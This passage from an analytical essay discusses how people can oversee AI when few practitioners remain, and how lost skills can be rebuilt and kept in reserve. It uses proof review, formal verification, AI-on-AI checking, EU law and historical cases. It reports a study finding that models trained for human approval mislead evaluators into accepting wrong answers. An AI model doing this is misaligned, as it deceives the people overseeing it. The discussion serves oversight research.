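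Nobody has used any of these models to estimate N* for a real profession. To do so, researchers would have to test learners working without AI and compare their results with those of the experts who taught them, as Adrian Bell did with weavers in Tonga. They would also have to repeat this as AI use grew, to see whether α and β were changing.

Even a careful study might not show whether a profession was large enough, because N* rises so steeply with the ratio of α to β. If researchers estimated the ratio at 7.5 but could be wrong by 10% in either direction, N* could be anywhere from about 480 to about 2,150. For a profession with 1,000 learners, that range would not show whether the skill was safe. Testing each new group of trainees without AI, to see whether the best still surpass their teachers, could reveal more.

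## Checking and correcting AI when few people can do the work

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter, makes sense as mathematics in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory dates from 1954 and describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists use it with great success, but they rely on approximations. Mathematical physicists had wanted a proof for the full quantum theory for decades, and nobody had found one. The result is the first part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize.

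In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to help turn them into scientific understanding. For the Yang–Mills proof, it approached the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee of five physicists that accepted the proof in November. Their review is an example of what experts still contribute when AI has done something no person had managed.

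### What the computer settled

The written version of the proof runs to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). A second version is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions, barring a bug in Lean itself.

Lean can't check whether the conclusion of a proof is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. A careless programmer might state it in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a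 meaningful statement.

A true statement that is weaker than the one announced is harder to notice than a false one, which causes trouble later because nobody can prove it. If someone announces that a number is divisible by four but correctly proves only that it is even, a computer will find nothing wrong with the proof.

The committee found a gap of this kind. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material does not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Credit is mainly a matter of fairness, but knowing where an idea came from also makes it easier for reviewers to look for hidden assumptions.

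Few people could have done this review. According to *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, most physicists didn't know enough mathematics to work on the problem, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and the problem looked too difficult to build a career on. Arthur Jaffe, one of the five reviewers, is a major figure in making theories like Yang–Mills rigorous, and he and Edward Witten wrote a standard description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. Michael Douglas has followed progress on it for twenty years. Gross made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory but is not known for this kind of mathematics. The blogger knew of no direct connection between the problem and the other two reviewers, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross and Jaffe are both in their eighties.

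### Why oversight might need practitioners

None of the five had been able to prove the result themselves, so people can oversee AI that is better than they are. But the five needed enough experience with such theories to know what properties a Yang–Mills theory must have. Without that experience, they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the formal theorem was the right one.

People who argue that oversight needs practitioners can point to several tasks that depend on this kind of experience. An overseer has to know what a good answer would contain to notice a mistake, especially an omission like the one in the tax advice about the condo. If a test could catch the mistake, someone has to design the test, as the committee did. And when a result fails, someone has to decide whether to fix it or discard it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and three were later retracted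 because of a sign error, according to Xena. A wrong sign may take a minute to correct or may invalidate the whole argument, and only a person or machine that understands the argument can tell which.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) separate the ability to delegate a task from the ability to judge the result. People can delegate work they don't know how to do, as most do when they hire an electrician. But they can check the result directly only if they have the skill, tools and authority to evaluate it. If they don't, the researchers suggest that a trusted third party could check it, such as a certified human expert, a panel or a specialised AI auditor.

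Not everyone who uses AI needs to be an expert, just as a householder can rely on an electrical inspector. But inspectors have to acquire their skill, and delegating work doesn't by itself give it to them. For chains in which one AI agent hands work to another, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work it commissioned and pass on a signed statement that it has done so. A person at the top of the chain could confirm that every statement was signed without knowing whether any of the checks were good.

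### Is checking easier than doing?

The most common reply is that overseers need much less skill than the people or machines they oversee. This is plainly true of some tasks. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 might require trying 24 primes. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a single multiplication, which someone can do without knowing how to find the factors.

Physicists had a similar experience in 2026. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that each would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90% of them when the researchers compared its answers with the human solutions. They then showed it those solutions and asked where it had gone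 wrong. It replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and it turned out to have 49 of the 50 right.

This means about five of the 50 expert solutions were wrong, and the experts had not noticed. But several experts saw their errors once the AI pointed them out, which suggests that it is easier to confirm a specific objection than to search a long calculation for a mistake. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now sends Astra roughly one of his old papers a day, and it comments on nearly all of them.

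Raju's physicists could recognise their mistakes because they knew how to do the calculations. People who know less, or have less time, can do much worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of a language model's answers. Before some of the tests, they trained the model to win human approval. The training didn't make its answers more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 points for programming tasks. With more time, people would presumably have caught more errors, but checking would have cost more.

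Checking is also hard when the outcome takes years to appear. A growth that an endoscopist misses may become cancer long after the examination, and a reviewer who reads only the report will find nothing wrong. To judge the work at the time, the reviewer has to examine the images again, which is much of the original job.

### Can a formal proof or an automatic test replace judgement?

Lean saved the committee from having to check 1,147 pages line by line before relying on any of them. The three papers retracted for a sign error all lacked Lean code, and a complete Lean proof of their claims would have caught the error. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count mathematical proofs and formally verified code among the tasks that people can delegate without trusting whoever does them.

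Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim. Douglas and colleagues described their early work as focused on this comparison, checking whether the definitions matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. For OpenAI's other results, Xena found that about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, or 13%, came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper.

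The comparison can be a large task. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and it treats the existence of a proof as the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable evidence, since a badly garbled statement would probably be false and have no proof, but a proof would not reveal that a statement was slightly too weak.

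Still, people only have to check a definition once. Lean's main library of mathematics contains definitions that human experts have reviewed. Every later proof can use them, so a few experts can support a huge number of proofs. In fields like this, automatic checking greatly reduces the number of practitioners needed, though some are still necessary.

Other fields have nothing as strict as Lean. Automatic tests of a program catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and a test can itself be wrong. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit of popular physics tests for AI by faculty and graduate researchers at Yale. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32% on one of the tests and 47% on the physics part of another. The auditors concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the best models were close to the maximum on leading tests. Anyone who relied on the published scores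 would have badly underestimated the AI, and it took physicists to find that the tests were at fault.

For some questions, nobody can write a test. Sous argues that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation is worth doing. Theorists of quantum gravity don't agree on what a solution should look like, and the machines needed to observe the relevant effects are far beyond current technology. Huxiu points out that AI can therefore produce consistent theories that no one can test. Many professional decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, are also hard to test, though less so.

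### Can AI check AI?

Astra found mistakes that leading physicists had missed, which suggests that AI can also check difficult work. An AI reviewer can also read all of the work rather than only the sample a person can read. AI review works best when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the system that did the work.

Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 reports, and a second system reviews them all and misses a tenth of the errors at random, leaving five. If 20 of the 50 errors instead come from a misconception that both systems share, the reviewer misses all 20 and a tenth of the other 30, leaving 23. A third system with the same misconception would reduce the number only to about 20, however good it was otherwise. Someone who doesn't share the misconception could catch many of the remaining errors, even if they were less accurate overall than any of the systems.

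Models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture", in which so many systems depend on a few underlying models that one flaw can cause failures everywhere. Developers could reduce this risk by building AI reviewers from different data and methods, but they would still need a way to measure how many errors the systems share, and they couldn't learn this from how often the systems agree.

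Human experts share misconceptions too, especially if they trained in the same place. Professional Go openings have grown more similar, which suggests that experts who learn from the same AI systems may also come to share those systems' misconceptions. A reviewer who learned the work without AI is more likely to give an independent opinion, which is a reason to value unaided skill even where AI is more accurate.

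People are also needed when AI systems disagree with each other or with the accepted answer. Astra's claim that the physicists were wrong was unverified until they rechecked their calculations. If they had been unable to follow its argument, they would have had to choose between trusting the AI and trusting an answer key that turned out to be wrong in about one case in ten.

### How many experts are enough?

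Five people were enough for Yang–Mills, and once experts have checked a proof properly, it doesn't need to be checked again. Where AI produces a few important results that everyone can reuse, society may need only a small group of excellent reviewers. Fogbank was similar in one respect, since a single team could solve the problem for the whole country.

Most expert work has to be checked case by case. Suppose a field has 100 practitioners, and checking a piece of work takes a quarter of the time it takes to do it. Working full time, they can check as much as 400 people would produce. If AI raises the field's output tenfold, it needs 250 reviewers. The field could check only a sample, or only the cases with the highest stakes. But reviewers who spend all their time checking AI's work do none of their own, and may lose the skill they need to check it, as pilots seem to have lost some of theirs.

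Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. They borrow the term "span of control" from studies of management, where the right number of workers per manager depends on the task. They give no figure for AI, and a figure from one field would be of little use in another.

Physicists are already short of reviewing time. Huxiu reports that high-energy theory submissions to the main online archive of physics papers rose by about 30% in a year, after two decades of annual growth no higher than 8%. The Yang–Mills committee plans to recruit more experts, and Douglas and colleagues say they cannot promise to review all the other proofs people send them. Mathematicians had objected to the committee keeping the material private while it worked. The committee released the rest of it on 25 November, a month after the announcement,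 and marked each item it had not yet assessed. Anyone can now look for mistakes, but publication adds few people who can judge whether the theorem is the right one.

A small group also has to replace its members. According to Huxiu, physicists used to develop their intuition and judgement partly by doing long calculations as students. AI now does many of these, and Raju has stopped taking new PhD students for the time being. One physicist's decision is weak evidence about the whole field, and AI could also attract people to it. 4 gravitons suggests that famous problems have become more tempting now that people can try one without first devoting a career to becoming the right kind of expert. But people who do this without becoming experts create more work to check without increasing the number of people who can check it. Programming has the same problem if beginners review code before learning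 to write it.

### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

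The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Neither article specifies how competent an overseer must be, or whether "competence" includes being able to do the work without AI. A hospital could read the term as requiring a doctor who can still make the diagnosis alone, or someone who has taken a course on the software. Neither article requires overseers to take a test that would reveal a decline in their skill, or to practise without AI, as aviation rules require pilots to have flown recently.

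The Act also places the duty on each organisation separately. An employer can meet it for years by hiring people who trained before AI did the junior work, without training anyone itself. Because neither article obliges anyone to train successors, every employer in a profession could do this and comply with Article 26 until the last of those people retired.

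## Rebuilding a lost skill, and keeping one in reserve

If a profession's last practitioners retire while AI is working well, people may not miss them for years. The loss becomes urgent if the AI breaks down, if its owner or a government withdraws it, or if someone discovers it has been making serious mistakes. The harm depends largely on how long people must manage without the AI and what else they have lost at the same time.

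### Hours, months or a ruined industry

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed the first of its faults in about half an hour, while some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Such outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail together (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026). The companies have not confirmed a common cause. Still, a firm that used one of these services as the backup for another could have lost both.

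Most work can wait a few hours, but Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a longer break in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* They asked frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. The ten people whose diaries they analysed, six of them students, put tasks off, accepted lower standards or worked overtime. Some turned to other people for help and found them more useful than AI. One junior developer described themselves as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues think the disruption shows how people have reorganised their work around AI, rather than proving lost skill. The participants also knew they would soon have AI back, so they had little reason to relearn anything.

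In 2023, Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT for about a month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined the ban's short-run effects on programmers who used the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the summary in *Beyond Code* (2025), Italian users' output did not change significantly overall, and less experienced users produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was then only a few months old, so nobody had relied on it long enough to forget much. The accountants who lost their automated system after more than ten years had forgotten parts of their job, and their case is a better guide to the effects of a lasting loss.

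When AI proves wrong, people have to redo old work as well as take over new work. Suppose a hospital that takes 50,000 scans a year learns that its software has been missing one kind of tumour for two years. To re-read the 100,000 old scans within six months while also reading 25,000 new ones, its doctors would have to read five times as many as usual. If AI gets worse but stays available, people may not go back to unaided work. In Lambiotte's main example, they went back only when AI-assisted work was worth about a third of an expert's.

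A war or other catastrophe could destroy records and industry along with the AI. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that people would probably rebuild civilisation after a collapse, because isolated peoples have founded civilisations several times and survivors could salvage materials from the ruins. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill also expects recovery, but worries that people may burn the easily mined coal that survivors would need to industrialise again. Both arguments concern humanity's prospects over centuries, so they offer little reassurance about any one skill, or for a patient who needs an operation next month.

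### What recovery draws on

The Americans who remade Fogbank had money, time, old records and samples of the original, and the Inughuit had teachers from Baffin Island. Dependence on AI could weaken most of these resources, though AI could also strengthen some.

| Resource | How dependence on AI could reduce it | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving experts | Fewer people practise, and the rest grow rusty or retire | Experts save time that they could spend teaching |
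| Records | People write down less about how they reached a decision | AI can transcribe experts' explanations and search old files |
| Working examples | Recent examples show AI's results and not an expert's method | There is more finished work to study |
| Time | A small staff cannot keep up with the work while it retrains | A second AI system may keep the service running |
| Money | Employers close training programmes and may have to pay to restart them | Employers save money that they could spend on training |
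| Outside teachers | Other firms and countries may have dropped the same skill | An AI tutor may replace some of them |

Much of the last column depends on some AI still working. A hospital could prepare by keeping a copy of a model on its own computers. But if it stopped using AI because of mistakes, it would have to make sure the AI tutor didn't teach those same mistakes.

With a reliable tutor, people may regain a skill much faster than the makers of kayaks or Fogbank did. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people taught by AI tutors that give hints instead of answers have not yet done better at unaided work than people who learned without AI. But the high-school students in Bastani's trial already had teachers. After a profession has lost its practitioners, there may be no one left to teach it, and an AI tutor only as good as ordinary lessons would be very valuable.

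The way the tutor helps also matters. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when they had to give up less to get its help, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much they still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked. The study suggests a tutor should encourage a first attempt, delay its help and start with partial hints. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which could explain their worse results, but the advice fits what happened in the programming trial.

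Recordings made before the experts leave could also help. A surgeon might explain each decision aloud during an operation, including any mistakes and how to correct them. A trainee could pause the recording and decide what to do next before seeing the surgeon's choice. This would preserve much more than a manual does, but not things the expert never knew, such as the impurity in Fogbank. Trainees also could not learn what is wrong with their own technique from a recording alone.

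### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy let its skill in celestial navigation lapse, then restored it while other people could still teach it. Navigators use a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, and calculate the ship's position from it. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), whereas by 1995 GPS could find a position to within feet.

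The Naval Academy cut its celestial navigation course in 1998 and added lessons on computer navigation, and the Navy ended celestial training in the fleet in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the academy's own account, dates the academy's cut to 2006, perhaps because some lessons continued after the full course ended. The cuts were sensible because the new electronic system was complex and, as the admiral in charge of training said in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), "we don't have infinite training time available".

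Training for ships' navigators returned in 2011, and the academy resumed teaching the skill in the summer of 2015. The Navy had become worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS, or shoot down the satellites. Electrical faults could also disable a ship's equipment. The electronic systems had become easier to use, which freed some training time.

The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its lessons. The Naval Academy also still had its sextants. But the Navigation Foundation, another possible source of teachers, had disbanded in 2002. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, had founded it in the early 1980s to keep people proficient, and at its peak it had more than 500 navigators. Carraway said it disbanded because "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

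The Navy aimed to train only some officers to use celestial navigation themselves. The academy's students get three hours of classroom teaching, and nearly 600 a year also see the method used at sea during summer training. Officers at the Surface Warfare School get 26 hours, including practice with a sextant, according to the magazine Ocean Navigator. Three hours is too little to learn how to navigate across an ocean, but it is enough to learn that the method exists and what it can do. The longer course trains people who could take over.

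Celestial navigation is also an easy skill to keep in reserve because it hardly changes. A programmer or surgeon in reserve would have to keep up with new software, drugs and equipment, so three hours, or even 26, would cover little of what they needed to learn.

### A shrine that carpenters rebuild every twenty years

Builders at Ise Jingu, Japan's most revered Shinto shrine, practise traditional techniques by dismantling the complex and rebuilding it about every 20 years. The first rebuilding was in 690, and the 63rd is due to finish in 2033. The Independent's *Why Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* puts the cost of the current rebuilding at $390 million, or roughly $20 million for each year of the cycle. Ten carpenters' studios work at the shrine permanently, and others join them for the rebuilding. Craftspeople also remake 1,576 vestments and treasures,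 according to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*.

The purpose is religious, but the schedule is also good for teaching. Someone who first helps at 20 can take a leading part at 40 and advise the next generation at 60. *Ise Jingu*, from Japan's ministry of land and transport (MLIT), says that the work helps builders hand on ancient techniques.

The schedule has also failed. Civil war stopped the rebuilding after 1462, and work did not resume until 1585, when nobody who had worked on the previous shrine could still have been alive. According to Inoue's *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi*, the priests and carpenters had no exact memory of the old buildings and rebuilt them "without precision". Inoue argues that today's shrine differs from the original as a result.

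Japan still had carpenters, so Ise lost less than a society would in a disaster that wiped out whole industries. But even with skilled builders from a related tradition, people recovered only an approximation of what had been lost. The method is also hard to copy, since few professions have a patron willing to pay for the same work every 20 years. Many other shrines were once rebuilt regularly but no longer are.

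### Grading crafts before they disappear

Most crafts have no such patron. The charity Heritage Crafts tries to identify those in danger while someone can still teach them. For the 2025 edition of its Red List, it contacted more than 900 organisations and individuals, as it explains in *The Red List of Endangered Crafts*. It graded each craft by the number of skilled makers and trainees, and by less measurable things such as training opportunities and market trends. Benchpeg gives the results for 285 crafts:

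| Grade | Meaning | Crafts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extirpated | Nobody practises it in the UK any more | 5 (the remainder of the 285) |
| Critically endangered | At serious risk of ending, for example because makers are few or have no way to pass on the skill | 72 |
| Endangered | Enough makers to teach the next generation, but serious concerns about the future | 93 |
| Currently viable | Not in any of the other grades | 115 |

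Two crafts show how much a skill's survival depends on its last expert. Sieve and riddle making was already listed as extinct when a woodturner, Steve Overthrow, became curious about it, but the last maker, Mike Turnock, was still able to teach him. Overthrow told Homo Faber, a guide to craftspeople, that he learned things from Turnock that he could not have found anywhere else. He opened his business in 2019. The Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019) listed mould and deckle making, which produces the frames for making paper by hand, as newly extinct. The craft's last practitioner, Ron MacDonald, had died in 2017.

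A skill that no one practices may therefore still be recoverable while a former practitioner is alive and willing to teach it. A similar list for professions that use AI would need to count former practitioners separately and record their ages.

### How much practice without AI?

A profession could avoid much of this trouble by requiring its members to do some work without AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with AI and increasingly difficult work without it, and recording how skills develop. The study's participants did not practise this way, so the recommendation relies on older research into how people become experts.

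In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) analyse when people should work without AI even though it is available. In their model, people must do the task themselves whenever they have no access to AI. The best amount of AI use depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often AI is available. People should use AI whenever they can for some tasks and never use it for others.

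An example with invented numbers shows why. A doctor reads 1,000 scans a year and misses something in 3% of them with AI. Without AI, the doctor misses something in 5% when in practice and 15% when out of practice. Reading 200 scans a year without AI is enough to stay in practice.

| What the doctor does | Scans with a miss if AI is unavailable for 20 | Scans with a miss if AI is unavailable for 100 |
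|---|---|---|
| Uses AI whenever it is available | about 32 | 42 |
| Reads 200 scans unaided and uses AI for the rest | 34 | 34 |
| Never uses AI | 50 | 50 |

If AI is nearly always available, the practice does slightly more harm than good. It becomes worthwhile once AI is unavailable for more than about 33 scans a year. If the skill faded so fast that the doctor had to read all 1,000 scans unaided to keep it, and AI was unavailable for 400 of them, never using AI would be best, with 50 misses instead of 78.

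A doctor can avoid most of the harm to their skill by reading each scan alone and recording an answer before looking at the AI's findings. Patients still benefit from the AI, and the main drawback is the extra time. If this adds five minutes per scan, a doctor who reads 200 scans a year this way spends about 17 more hours on them. But doctors who know that AI will check their work may search less carefully, so hospitals should score the answers doctors record before seeing the AI's findings, and occasionally switch the AI off.

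Nobody knows how many unaided cases people in most professions would need to stay proficient. OptiBreech's minimum of three births a year is a standard for one skill, and the results for pilots suggest that people must practise planning and diagnosis as well as the physical work. Requiring the same amount of practice from everyone would be wasteful. Newcomers need the most unaided work because they are still acquiring the skill, and people who teach or would take over in an emergency need enough to stay proficient. Others could use AI freely if they could call on someone who has kept the skill.

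The example assumes that being out of practice does not affect the doctor's results with AI. Practice is worth more if skilled people also get better results with AI. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) divides the productivity gain from AI into a part that is the same for any worker and a part that grows with the worker's expertise. If the second part is large, an employer loses money when skills fade, even if the AI never fails.

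### Which skills deserve a reserve

Reserves are expensive, and people will never need most of the skills kept in them. If navies had kept every obsolete skill, sailors would have had little time to learn new ones. The case for a reserve also weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because people have to step in less often. Relying on AI may also harm skills less than many people fear. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the limited field evidence that using AI makes people perform worse without it with a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies.

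These are good reasons not to keep every skill, but employers left to themselves would probably keep too little. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that must decide how much skill to preserve in case AI fails. Workers can take their skill to another employer, so the firm may pay for practice that benefits a competitor. Practice also reduces output, because AI often does the work better. However, workers have a reason to leave a job that teaches them little, which gives the firm some incentive to provide practice. Where that incentive is too weak, a professional body or government could share the cost among all the employers that would need help if AI failed.

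A rough calculation can rule out many skills as candidates for a reserve. If a reserve costs $1 million a year and there is a one-in-fifty chance each year of needing it, it must prevent more than $50 million of harm each time it is needed to be worth paying for. Translating routine business email would fail, because the work can usually wait and many bilingual people could do it adequately. Emergency surgery might pass, because patients cannot wait and surgeons take years to train. The chance of needing a reserve is mostly a guess, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with a much higher and a much lower figure.

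A reserve is worth more if nobody elsewhere practises the skill, or if people also need it to check what AI produces. A second AI system is worth considering as a cheaper backup if it runs in a different data centre and does not make the same mistakes as the first.

Where the answer is unclear, a profession can start with the cheapest measures. It can keep the old equipment, record its experts at work and stay in touch with those who retire. It can then pay a few people to practise and teach, because expanding a small group is much easier than starting again with nobody. If the work could not wait for that group to grow, the profession would need a larger core. It could estimate the size of that core from the training time and the deadline, as in the rebuilding calculation for submarine designers.
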